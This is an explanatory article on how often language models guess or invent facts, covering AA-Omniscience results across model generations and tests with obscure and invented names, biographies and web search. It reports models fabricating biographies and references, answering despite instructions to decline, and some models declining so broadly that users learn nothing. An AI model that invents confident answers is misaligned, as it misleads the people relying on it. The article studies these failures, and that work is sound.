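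At launch, only three of the 36 models scored above zero: Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8. Newer models did not always guess less. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, had a guessing rate of 51% in Jackson and colleagues' launch results, while the much newer GPT-5 had a rate of 81% at its high reasoning setting.

### Ten months of results on the same questions

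Artificial Analysis used the first version until autumn 2026, so several model families can be followed on the same test. In the table below, the figures for the first three models come from Jackson and colleagues, and those for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview come from the DeepLearning.AI item *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in September. The error rates are calculated from the other two columns.

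| | Accuracy | Guessing rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 58% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 88% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | about 49% | about 22% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 64% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 73% | 24% |

In the row for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the 55% accuracy comes from the March 2026 results on Jackson and colleagues' test. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it a score of 40, seven points above the previous leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which therefore scored 33. Subtracting 33 from 55 gives about 22% wrong answers, and the guessing rate is calculated from that figure.

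The best model tested at launch got 39% of the questions right, and Fable 5.1 got 67%. Much of this improvement may be due to size. Artificial Analysis observes a strong relationship between accuracy and size among models whose parameters are public, which fits what Smith and colleagues found for scholarly references.

The guessing rate followed no such trend. Among Claude models, it went from 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus to 73% for Fable 5.1, with rises and falls in between. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5 gained seven points over Opus 4.8, while its guessing rate rose 14 points to 50%. If those seven points refer to the overall score, accuracy must have risen by roughly nine or ten points to make up for the extra guesses.

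The fall in Claude's error rate from 31% to 24% came entirely from greater knowledge. If Fable 5.1 had guessed as rarely as Claude 4.1 Opus, its error rate would have been about 16%, so the extra guessing cancelled about half of the potential improvement.

Google's models show the opposite pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview knew about as much as Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but its error rate was little more than half as high because it guessed much less. This is the clearest case of a large model improving without learning more. Either greater caution or better selectivity could explain the improvement. If the model had only become more cautious, its accuracy should have fallen noticeably, because it would also have withheld some correct answers. Accuracy barely changed, which suggests that selectivity played a part, unless the newer model had also learned enough to make up for the loss.

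OpenAI's large models changed later. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship more than a year after GPT-5, has a guessing rate of 92% at its maximum reasoning setting. It answered nearly every question it could not get right, despite an instruction to decline when unsure. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, has a guessing rate of 51%, with accuracy four points higher.

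Guessing less accounts for an estimated 16 or so points of the 20-point drop in the error rate, and knowing more accounts for the rest. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 on Jackson and colleagues' test at its high setting and 43 at the next one up. If it also scored about 43 at its maximum setting, its guessing rate of 51% implies an accuracy of about 62% and an error rate of 19%. GPT-5.6 Sol would then have answered about 58% of questions correctly and 39% incorrectly. If Sol had gained four points of accuracy but kept guessing at the same rate, its error rate would have fallen only to 35%.

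Over the longer period, greater knowledge mattered as much as less guessing. GPT-5 had an error rate of 49%. Matching GPT-6 Astra on either knowledge or guessing rate alone would have lowered this to about 31%, and matching it on both would have lowered it to 19%.

### When a higher guessing rate is not a change in behavior

Artificial Analysis writes that Fable 5.1 hallucinates more than Fable 5, because its guessing rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. That is true by the firm's definition, but part of the rise comes from how the rate is calculated. It covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, and this group shrinks as the model gets more answers right.

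Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20. Its guessing rate is 20 out of the 40 it did not answer correctly, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to 10 of the questions it declined, it gets 70 right, 20 wrong and declines 10, and its guessing rate becomes 20 out of 30, or 67%. The rate rises even though the model makes no new errors and its users are no worse off.

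This accounts for some of the rise in Fable 5.1's guessing rate. Its accuracy rose by 1.8 points. If Fable 5 had declined all of those questions, and the number of wrong answers had stayed the same, the guessing rate would have gone up to about 67%. The rest of the rise, from 67% to 73%, comes from additional wrong answers. The error rate went from 22.0% to 23.8%, so the new model gave roughly one more wrong answer for each additional right one, which is why the two models' overall scores were level.

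A model can therefore know more and also be more willing to guess, but the error rate is the better guide to how much more willing it is. The error rate also falls when a model learns more, even if it handles what it doesn't know in the same way. Someone comparing two generations therefore needs accuracy and one of the other two rates.

The Claude results are also slightly uncertain because Anthropic routes some requests that its safety systems flag to an older Claude model. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 in June, this happened in about 8% of tasks across all its benchmarks, mostly on scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. A few of the answers credited to Fable 5 therefore came from Claude Opus 4.8. The September figures for Fable 5 also imply a score of about 43, rather than the 40 Artificial Analysis gave it at launch, so differences of two or three points between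 models deserve little weight.

### Version 1.1 and the latest scores

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the changes. The new version has 3,000 questions. The firm removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 from the first version that it had made public, added new ones, and corrected those that were ambiguous or wrong. A different model now grades the answers. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, and Artificial Analysis warns that most models score lower on the new one because the questions are different, not because the models got worse.

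Claude Fable 5.2 takes the top three places in version 1.1, at three different reasoning settings. At its maximum setting, it has 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. It therefore gets about 12% of the questions wrong and has a guessing rate of about 57%. Because Artificial Analysis rounds its scores, the guessing rate could be from 51% to 63%.

Fable 5.1 had 67% accuracy on the old version. The two figures don't show how much accuracy improved, but it's fairly safe to say that it did, since a model that had learned nothing new would most likely have scored lower on the new questions. It's harder to tell whether Fable 5.2 guesses less than Fable 5.1, because removing easy questions changes which ones a model fails on, and it may be better or worse at recognising that it can't answer those.

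Google's Gemini 4 models had the lowest guessing rates, at 4% for both Gemini 4 Carbon on its medium setting and Gemini 4 Argon on its high setting. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a rate of 88% on the old test. A difference in questions is very unlikely to explain a gap that large, so Google's models now guess far less than they did about a year ago.

It is less clear how many correct answers the Gemini models missed by guessing so rarely. Fable 5.2's third-best setting has a net score of 64, so neither Gemini setting can have scored higher. With a guessing rate of 4%, this limits their accuracy to about 65%, at least 14 points below Fable 5.2's best. The gap could come partly from missing knowledge and partly from correct answers that the Gemini models held back. Separating the two would take a second run in which the models had to guess, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini.

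Which of these models is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, Fable 5.2 wins. With a penalty of three, its score would drop from 67 to about 43, and a Gemini 4 model with a 4% guessing rate would beat it if it answered more than about half of the questions correctly. With a penalty of nine, Fable 5.2 would score below zero. These comparisons assume the models would behave the same way under a different penalty, which they might not if the instruction mentioned it. A high penalty seems more appropriate for questions about a private person, where a false claim could do real damage.

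Very small models can also get low guessing rates by declining nearly every question, as LFM3-1.7B did with 8%. In September, the lowest rate on Jackson and colleagues' original test was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, an even smaller model. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model's answers are reliable. For example, a model that gets 5% of the questions right and guesses wrongly on 8% of the rest would decline about 87% of the test, but would be wrong more often than right when it did answer.

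### A leaderboard that now rewards declining

Kalai and colleagues argued that models guess because the main benchmarks give no credit for declining to answer. At least one well-known ranking now gives such credit. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests in its Intelligence Index, and one of them, AA-Omniscience, counts for 15% of the total. According to the firm's methodology page, 10 of those percentage points depend on accuracy and 5 on one minus the guessing rate. Developers who want to rank high in the index therefore have a reason to make their models decline when unsure.

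The formula can lower a very accurate model's score when the model learns more, though. Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right and 12% wrong, with about 9% neither. Suppose it learns enough to answer another 1% of the questions correctly, all of which it used to decline. Its accuracy rises by one point, which adds 0.10 to the index, but its guessing rate rises from 57% to 60%, which subtracts 0.14. The index falls by about 0.04 even though the model makes no new errors. The loss is tiny, but using the net score or the error rate would have avoided it.

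This doesn't show that the index caused GPT-6 Astra or the Gemini 4 models to guess less. Claude Fable 5.1 guessed more than its predecessor even though AA-Omniscience was already part of the index, so if companies responded to the index, they evidently did so in different ways.

### OpenAI's own tests in 2026

The hallucination sections of OpenAI's 2026 system cards replace the SimpleQA test used in the GPT-5 card with ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI removes identifying details, has the new model respond to the same conversations and counts the errors. These are not closed-book tests of memory, so they can't isolate a model's knowledge or its tendency to decline to answer, but they offer a rough check on the trend.

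OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports that individual claims by GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI explains that the newer model makes more claims per response. For example, a response with 20 claims, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, has about a 64% chance of containing an error. If the chance of error per claim falls by 23% but the response makes 26 claims, it still has about a 64% chance of containing an error.

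OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made only slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 in these conversations, though it was much less likely to repeat the specific error that a user had flagged. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially when it did little reasoning before answering. AA-Omniscience also shows the big improvement between these two models, which makes it less likely that either result is a quirk of one test.

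The choice of conversations somewhat favors new models. OpenAI picked conversations in which earlier models had made errors, partly by chance. A new model that was no better overall would avoid some of those errors by chance and make others in conversations that the test leaves out. This bias affects the repeated-error measure most.

OpenAI also looked at ordinary ChatGPT conversations that it had not selected for errors. It found signs that GPT-5.5 fabricated more facts than GPT-5.4. It suspects that part of this increase is not real, because removing identifying details from conversations can make a correct answer look invented. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI estimated a 10% reduction in cases where the model concealed its uncertainty.

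### Invented references

Made-up scholarly references were one of the best-known failures of early chatbots. In November 2026, Owen Queen and a colleague at Stanford retested 50 previously reported model behaviors on 20 models and found that invented references had almost disappeared. Naboulsi's test had found invented citations in over half of the answers from a group of open models trained as assistants. These results need not conflict, because the tests used different models and requests, and a failure can persist in some open models after it has become rare elsewhere.

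The Stanford result is good evidence that the improvement users have noticed is real, but weaker evidence about its cause. References could have become more reliable because models remember more papers, decline to cite when unsure, or look papers up. A reference is also easier to get right than a fact about an obscure person, because most publications appear on several websites, while many people appear on none.

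### Does it matter how a model does without search?

Most people use assistants that can search, so one might object that closed-book scores measure a situation that rarely occurs. If ChatGPT can look somebody up, it makes little difference whether the underlying model would have invented a birthday from memory. On this view, Fable 5.2's guessing rate has little practical importance, and developers would do better to improve search.

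A product that searched on every question about a person would depend much less on the model's memory. But OpenAI points out that although ChatGPT has browsing on by default, many requests from developers who build on its models use no browsing tools. Those developers' customers get answers the model produced without searching, and often don't know it.

A model also has to know what to search for. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question about MCP, which in AI stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. A model that doesn't know this might search for "Multi Client Persistence" and get useless results. Searches for people can fail in the same way. When several people share a name, it helps to know that the institution in the question is a music school, or that a job title belongs to a particular country's civil service.

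A model with access to search must also decide when to use it. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model that judges its own limits poorly will use tools when it doesn't need them and ignore them when it does. They suggest that models like Claude 4.5 Haiku, which knew little but seldom guessed, may suit systems that pass difficult questions to outside tools. If a model with GPT-5.6 Sol's guessing rate of 92% searched only when it would otherwise decline, it would search for at most 8% of the questions it would otherwise get wrong or leave unanswered. Real products need not work this way, because developers can train a model to search at a much lower level of doubt than would make it decline. A high closed-book guessing rate is a reason to check how a product decides to search, but it doesn't prove that the product decides badly.

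Looking things up is also impractical for much of what AI agents do, a point the AI researchers Florian Brand and Maksym Andriushchenko have discussed. An agent that writes software or a long report relies on hundreds of small facts, too many to look up each one. Suppose it draws on 200 facts from memory, recalls 98% of them correctly and guesses wrongly at two of the other four. Those two errors go into the work, and later steps may build on them. The agent also has a less obvious reason to search when a name comes up in passing in a report than when a user asks directly who somebody is.

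When a search for an obscure person finds nothing, the model is in nearly the same position as one without search, except that the empty results are a sign that little is known about the person. A cautious model will then avoid guessing, but one that tends to answer every question may guess anyway.

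## Tests with obscure people and invented names

AA-Omniscience relies on authoritative sources, and few exist for obscure people. Researchers have mostly tested how models treat unfamiliar names by inventing names and counting how often a model describes them as real, or by asking about real things that few people have written about.

The same model can do well with invented names and badly with obscure people. An obscure person usually appears only briefly in the training text, such as on a staff page or in a list of race results. That is too little for the model to learn the person's birthday, but it may make the name look familiar. An invented name doesn't appear there at all, although its parts may.

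### Real and fabricated artworks and papers

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) directly compared questions about obscure and invented things in *HALLUHARD*. Most of their work concerns long conversations with and without web search, but they also wrote 350 short questions, 50 in each of seven categories. One category covered real artworks by lesser-known artists in local galleries, and another covered artworks that do not exist. A third covered real research papers with fewer than 50 citations, and a fourth covered papers with made-up titles. The last three, in history, geography and science, asked about facts that were either extremely obscure or invented, such as the official elevation of "Mount Everbriar".

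The researchers used the same question templates for real and invented artworks and papers, so the wording could not reveal which were real. For example, they asked for the dimensions of *Surface 6*, a real work by Abir Karmakar, and the name of the gallery that represents *Fragments of the Lost Meridian*, an invented work attributed to Aisha K. Belmonte.

Models declined to answer much more often when the artwork or paper was fabricated than when it was real. They struggled with the real ones, often making up an answer. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure items fall in a "dangerous middle zone", where a model has seen just enough to have some chance of being right and so has an incentive to guess.

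The incentive may be only part of the explanation. Some of the questions asked for a paper's DOI, the code publishers use to identify it. A model that has not memorised a DOI has practically no chance of guessing it, whether or not the paper is real, so a model that estimated its chances accurately would decline in both cases. It seems more likely that slight familiarity with a real paper makes the model overestimate its chance of answering correctly, which is a failure of selectivity.

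The experiment included no questions about people, but the same thing probably happens with them. An assistant that correctly says it has never heard of the made-up Orson Kovacs could still invent a career for a real chemist with one staff page. If so, demonstrations with made-up names will make newer assistants look better than they are.

### Sixty thousand things that do not exist

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested models on 62,411 invented names. A program cut up the names of real events, creative works, diseases and legal terms and recombined the pieces, producing names such as "Delta Air train crash" and "levamisole dermatitis". The researchers then searched 3.4 billion documents for each candidate and threw out the 28% that appeared there. To avoid privacy problems, they also removed people's names from their source of creative works and places.

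Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered questions about the full set. They treated an invented name as real 33.4% of the time on average when asked what it meant, but only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. Gemma 3 12B, by far the worst of the six, said the invented "Delta Air train crash" happened in North Tarrytown, New York.

The models had the same knowledge in both cases, so they must often have had some reason to doubt a name but failed to use it when the question assumed the person existed. Part of the gap may come from the format, since a yes-or-no question makes it easy to say no. But most questions about people, such as when someone was born, assume that the person exists.

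Jung and Gonen also tested several of Google's Gemini models on a subset of 1,200 invented events, works and places. The table shows the share each model treated as real.

| | Does it exist? | What is it? | When was it? | Where was it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 32% | 38% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9% | 19% | 11% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9% | 31% | 14% | 28% |

In these tests, newer Gemini Flash models did not always invent less than older ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash invented far fewer dates and places than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Gemini 3.6 Flash invented more than 3.5 Flash, though still fewer than 2.5 Flash. When asked what an invented technical term meant, Gemini 2.5 Flash made up a meaning 33% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 37% and Gemini 3.6 Flash 42%.

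Newer models do better on other tests with invented names. *Score Calculation*, from the German infection research centre Helmholtz HZI, describes a test of 57 models on 200 made-up species names. The leading models gave moderate or extensive false descriptions at most 0.5% of the time, and the weakest did so about 65% of the time. Because the leading models make almost no errors, the test can't show which of them is best. It also rewards a model for declining everything, as does any test that uses only invented names.

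*HalluLens* (2025) includes two similar tasks. One uses made-up names of animals, plants and medicines, such as "Penapis lusitanica", which a tester can check against a fixed list of real names. The other uses businesses, events and products invented by language models. *HalluLens* measures the false acceptance rate, which is the share of invented names that a model describes.

### Do models decline only the invented names?

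To test whether the models declined selectively, Jung and Gonen asked the same kinds of questions about real concepts that appeared at least 500 times in the study's document collection. Most models declined the invented names much more often than these common concepts, so they were responding to something about the names. But the three models that declined the most invented names (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) also tended to decline more of the common concepts, which means some of their apparent success was general caution.

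The researchers also argue that invented names can stand in for rare real ones. Across eight models, the share of invented names a model declined correlated at 0.78 with the share of rare concepts it declined, but at only 0.31 with the share of common ones.

This is compatible with the gap that Fan and colleagues found. A correlation means that models which decline more invented names also tend to decline more rare ones, but a model's two rates can still be far apart. If every model's rate were 30 percentage points lower for rare names than for invented ones, the two rates would be perfectly correlated, but anyone who tested only invented names would still seriously underestimate how often the models answer questions about obscure things.

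The two studies also defined obscurity differently. For Jung and Gonen, a rare concept appeared at most 15 times in 3.4 billion documents. Lu and Zhang's small model learned hardly anything from so few appearances, so for models of modest size, a concept that rare may be almost the same as an invented one. A paper with 40 citations has probably been mentioned more often. Obscure people vary just as much, from a local councillor with a few dozen news stories to someone named once in a school newsletter, and models may give worse answers about the councillor.

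Another limitation is that Jung and Gonen counted how often models answered questions about rare concepts but did not check whether the answers were right. Their correlation is therefore about how willing models are to answer, and a general difference in caution between models would be enough to produce it.

A reply that declines to answer can still contain false claims. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that counted as declining and found false or invented claims about related things in 11 of them. When asked about the Delta Air train crash, Mistral 7B replied that it was not a widely known incident, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport.

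### Reasoning can help or hurt

Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that two such models were on average 24% worse at declining questions they should have declined than the ordinary models they were built from, although reasoning might be expected to help a model notice what it doesn't know. They compared DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The benchmark has 20 sets of questions, with more than 35,000 that a model should decline.

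Their written reasoning often included doubts, but they gave a definite answer anyway. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate on math and science problems but no better at declining to answer, and on one set of math problems it got worse at declining. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward causes this, since training of this kind usually rewards only a correct final answer. Kalai and colleagues described the same incentive, but in their account it came through leaderboards rather than directly from training.

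Later results are more mixed. Fan and colleagues tested models on the short questions about artworks and papers with reasoning on and off. GPT-5.2 declined significantly more often with reasoning on, especially when the item was real but obscure, while DeepSeek's model showed the opposite trend. The researchers suggest that effective reasoning makes a model more aware of what it doesn't know. The experiment can't show whether this is the reason, or whether OpenAI trained GPT-5.2 to decline when its reasoning turns up nothing and DeepSeek didn't train its model to do so.

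Jung and Gonen found that the reasoning models they tested invented more than most of the others. But gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, invented less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one. When asked for the date of an invented event or work, it gave one 38% of the time at medium and 56% at low. At medium, though, it finished only 48% of its answers to these questions before running out of space, and the unfinished answers aren't counted. If it ran out of space more often on the names it was most likely to invent something about, part of the improvement may not be real.

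The 24% figure should not be applied to reasoning models in general, because it comes from two open models and measures the effect of training a model to reason, which may differ from the effect of letting an already trained model reason for longer. But it does rule out the simple explanation that newer assistants decline more because they think before they answer.

### One researcher's own biography

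Few researchers have tested models on real people who are little known, partly because it is hard to establish the truth about them. In *MonperrusBench* (2026), Martin Monperrus got around this by testing models on himself. He is a software researcher in Sweden who is not widely known and has no known namesakes. He sent models the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" through the developers' programming interfaces, not the consumer apps, and counted the false statements in each reply. He says he tested 29 models, but his full results list 33.

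Thirteen models made no errors. The others mostly invented believable details, such as a PhD from the University of Bordeaux (his was from Rennes), an interest in photography, and awards he never won. Several dated his PhD to 2007 or 2009 instead of 2008, an error that an outside checker could easily have missed.

Newer models made fewer errors in some families. GPT-3.5 Turbo made five errors and GPT-4 made seven, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 made none. o4-mini made seven and GPT-5-mini made none, which fits the large difference between them on SimpleQA. But GPT-5.1 made two errors, and Grok 4 made nine, compared with four for Grok 3. Gemini 2.0 Flash made none, while the newer Gemini 3 Pro Preview made four, which is consistent with its high guessing rate on AA-Omniscience.

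One biography is very little evidence about any single model. A model that invents something in half of all biographies would still have an even chance of inventing nothing in this one. The pattern across 33 models is more informative, but the test used the same name for all of them, and some may have had more text about him in their training data than others.

The error count also depends on how much a model writes. The longest reply, from gpt-oss-20b, contained at least ten errors. The shortest, from gpt-5-nano, was about an eighth as long and contained none. Gpt-5-nano answered few SimpleQA questions correctly, so it is unlikely to have had much information about Monperrus and probably avoided errors by writing little. Monperrus did not count true statements, so his results can't show which models had accurate information about his career and which left out the details.

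One model in the test, Qwen3-235B, declined to write a biography and replied that there was no widely recognised figure called Martin Monperrus. Monperrus accepts that this is true but calls it a different kind of failure, because a user who wanted to know about him would have learned nothing.

He is also not typical of obscure people, because a researcher leaves publications, software and university pages, while most private individuals leave much less. His report lists the wrong answers next to the right ones and may end up in the training text of later models, which would be a problem for anyone repeating the test on them. Running the same test with several hundred volunteers who graded their own biographies in private would avoid most of these weaknesses.

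### What it costs to decline half the questions

Tests with real subjects can show what is lost when a model declines to answer. For *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) picked subjects at random from Wikidata, a public database with about 118 million entries on subjects such as people, businesses and paintings. They asked 25 models for an overview of about 200 words that had to include three specific facts, such as a person's occupation, place of birth and children.

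A program first sorted the replies into those where the model declined, those that matched the subject's description, and those about something that did not match. Robertson and colleagues report the mismatches as a share of attempted answers. This table converts them to shares of all questions.

| | Declined | Missed the subject | Matched the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 22% | 78% |
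| GPT-5-mini | 50% | 4% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| GPT-5 | 10% | 7% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 7% | 44% |

As on SimpleQA, the small GPT-5 model changed a lot and the large one only slightly. GPT-5-mini missed the subject 18 percentage points less often than GPT-4.1-mini, but it also described the right subject 32 percentage points less often. If describing the right subject earns one point, GPT-5-mini scores higher only when a miss loses more than about 1.8 points. That penalty seems too high for a painting but might be reasonable for a private person.

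The table also gives a rough estimate of selectivity. If the two small models knew the same amount, GPT-5-mini withheld about 82% of the answers that would have missed the subject and 40% of those that would have matched it. This gives a d′ of about 1.2, the same as the estimate from SimpleQA, though with somewhat more caution than in that estimate. The agreement is encouraging, but the models may well differ in knowledge, and the program's sorting of the replies matched human judgments only 79% of the time.

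Some of the answers GPT-5-mini withheld would have contained mistakes. Even when GPT-4.1-mini described the right subject, it got wrong or left out 38% of the requested facts. By declining, GPT-5-mini therefore gave up fewer than 32 points of fully correct answers.

The overall score reflects little of this drawback. A reply earns one point for each of the three facts, and declining also earns one point. Declining half the questions is therefore worth about 17 points out of 100. GPT-5-mini finished slightly ahead of GPT-4.1-mini, with 49.6 to 48.1. Robertson and colleagues recognise that a model which declines this often is much less useful. They recommend that it at least tell users where to find reliable information, as GPT-5 did when Monperrus asked for his biography.

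### Refusals on privacy grounds

A model may also decline because the question is about a private person. In their test, Robertson and colleagues counted refusals, deflections and statements that the name was unfamiliar all as declining. Some of the declined questions about people could therefore be privacy refusals, but the published totals don't separate them.

Privacy refusals can distort comparisons between model generations. Suppose an older model invents biographies for 60 of 100 obscure people, and a newer one replies to all 100 that it can't share information about private individuals. The error rate falls from 60% to zero, but the newer model may have learned only a rule about privacy.

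Such refusals probably hide more knowledge when the person is better known. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, notes that models often lump rarely mentioned people together, so they have trouble reconstructing details unique to any of them. A refusal is therefore unlikely to hide much about somebody who appears on a single web page, but it may hide facts the model could have recalled about a moderately well-known academic or local politician.

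Testers could reduce the problem by choosing people and facts for which privacy is a weak reason to refuse. A model that declines to name the employer of a minor engineer who died in 1890 is probably not protecting anybody. If it declines much more often for living people with equally thin records, the difference is a rough measure of how much privacy affects its refusals. Questions about invented events avoid the problem altogether, but they don't test how a model answers questions about people.

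### People who share a name

A biography can also be false even if every sentence is true of somebody. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) shows how this happens when several people share a name. The study prompted models to write biographies for 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, with an average of 4.6 entries per name. The models could combine one person's education with a namesake's career. A grader that checks each claim separately might find a source for every claim and miss that no such person exists.

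When asked about an obscure person, a model can make a simpler mistake and describe a better-known person with the same name. Deployed assistants have done this too. The model may have good reason to be confident in its facts, since they are correct for the better-known person. Making it more cautious about uncertain facts would therefore not help much, but having it ask the user which person they mean would.

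Shared names also cause problems in tests with invented people. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), a study that used made-up names, acknowledges that they may match those of private individuals. With ordinary names, a match is almost certain. If one person in 200 has a certain first name and one in 1,000 a certain surname, and the two are independent, a country of 60 million will have about 300 people with both. A grader may therefore give full marks to the answer "no such person exists", which is wrong, as well as to "I don't know of anyone by that name", which is right.

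Searching for the name beforehand only partly solves this. Jung and Gonen had a model with web search check a sample of their invented names, and it flagged 4.6% as real even though none had appeared in the 3.4 billion documents. Removing those names barely changed the results. The share would probably be higher for people's names, and many people have no web page that a search could find.

Testers who ask about real people can add details that show which person they mean. Robertson and colleagues gave years of birth and death, as in "Robin Williams (1951–2014)". For an obscure person, such details may also make guessing easier. A model told only that somebody was born in 1951 and taught at a music school in Leeds can write a believable biography, even if it has never come across the name.

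## Experiments that switch web search on and off

A tester can measure what search contributes by giving one model the same questions twice, once with search on and once with it off. Repeating the test with an older model also shows how much the newer model contributes, and whether search and the newer model remove the same errors. Few published tests cover all four combinations, but OpenAI ran one on biographies when it released GPT-5.

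### Biographies of notable people

The biography questions come from FActScore, and the error rate is the share of factual claims that were wrong. In OpenAI's tests, turning browsing on lowered the error rate from 24.2% to 5.7% for o3 and from 3.7% to 1.0% for gpt-5-thinking. The table adds the other models in OpenAI's charts.

| | Browsing off | Browsing on |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% |
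| o4-mini | 37.7% | 5.1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 7.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4o | 5.6% | – |
| gpt-5-main | 6.9% | – |

This way of matching the bars to the models agrees with OpenAI's statement that gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3 in both settings.

With browsing off, replacing o3 with gpt-5-thinking lowered the error rate by 20.5 percentage points. Giving o3 a browser lowered it by 18.5 points. Doing both lowered it by 23.2 points, less than the 39 points the two reductions add up to, because either change alone would have achieved 15.8 points of the improvement.

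Because of this overlap, each change's share of the improvement depends on which is counted first. The new model accounts for 88% of the improvement if it is counted first and 20% if browsing is, and browsing accounts for the rest in each case. Averaging the two orders attributes 12.6 points of the improvement to the new model and 10.6 to browsing.

Gpt-5-thinking made 85% fewer errors than o3 without browsing and 82% fewer with it. Browsing cut o3's errors by 76% and gpt-5-thinking's by 73%. Each change therefore reduced errors by about the same proportion with or without the other.

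However, o3 was an unusually bad starting point. The older GPT-4o had an error rate of 5.6% without browsing, less than a quarter of o3's. Much of the gain from o3 to gpt-5-thinking therefore came from fixing a problem that GPT-4o didn't have. Between GPT-4o without browsing and gpt-5-thinking with it, the error rate fell by 4.6 points. If the model is changed before browsing is turned on, the new model accounts for 1.9 points and browsing for 2.7. GPT-4o's direct successor, gpt-5-main, was slightly worse than GPT-4o on this test.

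More knowledge can't explain most of the gap between o3 and the GPT-5 reasoning models. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-nano got only 11% of the questions right and o3 got 54%, yet nano's biographies had about a third as many errors per claim as o3's. Nano must have kept mostly to claims it was likely to get right. It may have been better at identifying them, or it may have left out more of the doubtful ones. An error rate per claim doesn't show how many claims a model made, so a model can score well by writing a short biography that sticks to safe claims.

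Browsing helped o3 much less on LongFact, the other set of long answers, than on biographies. It cut LongFact errors by 24% on questions about concepts and by 35% on questions about particular people, places and things. Biographies contain many dates and job titles, which are much easier to copy from a web page than to recall.

The biography test says little about declining, because everyone in it is notable.

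OpenAI also compared the two reasoning models on prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations, with browsing on for both. The share of claims with an error was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, and 78% fewer responses had a major error. Both models had access to search, so access can't explain the difference, but gpt-5-thinking may have used search better. OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models to browse effectively as well as to make fewer errors from memory.

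### Short questions with easy answers to find

Search makes a bigger difference when a question has a single short answer that is easy to look up. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-4o Search Preview, a version of GPT-4o that can search, reached 90% accuracy on SimpleQA, and that GPT-5-thinking reached 95.1% with web search. Without search, GPT-4o scored 44% and GPT-5-thinking scored 55%. Adding search raised accuracy by 46 points for the older model and 40 for the newer one, while moving from the older model to the newer one raised it by only 11 points without search and 5 with it.

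With search, GPT-5-thinking answered at most 4.9% of the questions wrongly, compared with 40% from memory. It needed almost no caution to do this, because with search it could answer nearly every question. An older model with search also did far better than a newer one without it.

On the biographies, by contrast, gpt-5-thinking without browsing made fewer errors than o3 with browsing, probably because a biography can leave out a doubtful date. Search therefore matters more to someone asking when a little-known composer was born than to someone asking for a paragraph about a famous one. But search may help less with the little-known composer's birthday than it does on SimpleQA, because nearly all SimpleQA answers are online and the birthday may not be.

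Google's FACTS suite has one part that tests models from memory and another that tests them with search. The two parts use different questions, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure the effect of search. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* points out that Google created the benchmark and tops its leaderboard, although the company keeps some of the questions private and accepts outside models.

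### Real sources that don't support the claim

A model that searches can still cite a real page for something the page doesn't contain. Fan and colleagues designed the main part of *HALLUHARD* to catch this. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns.

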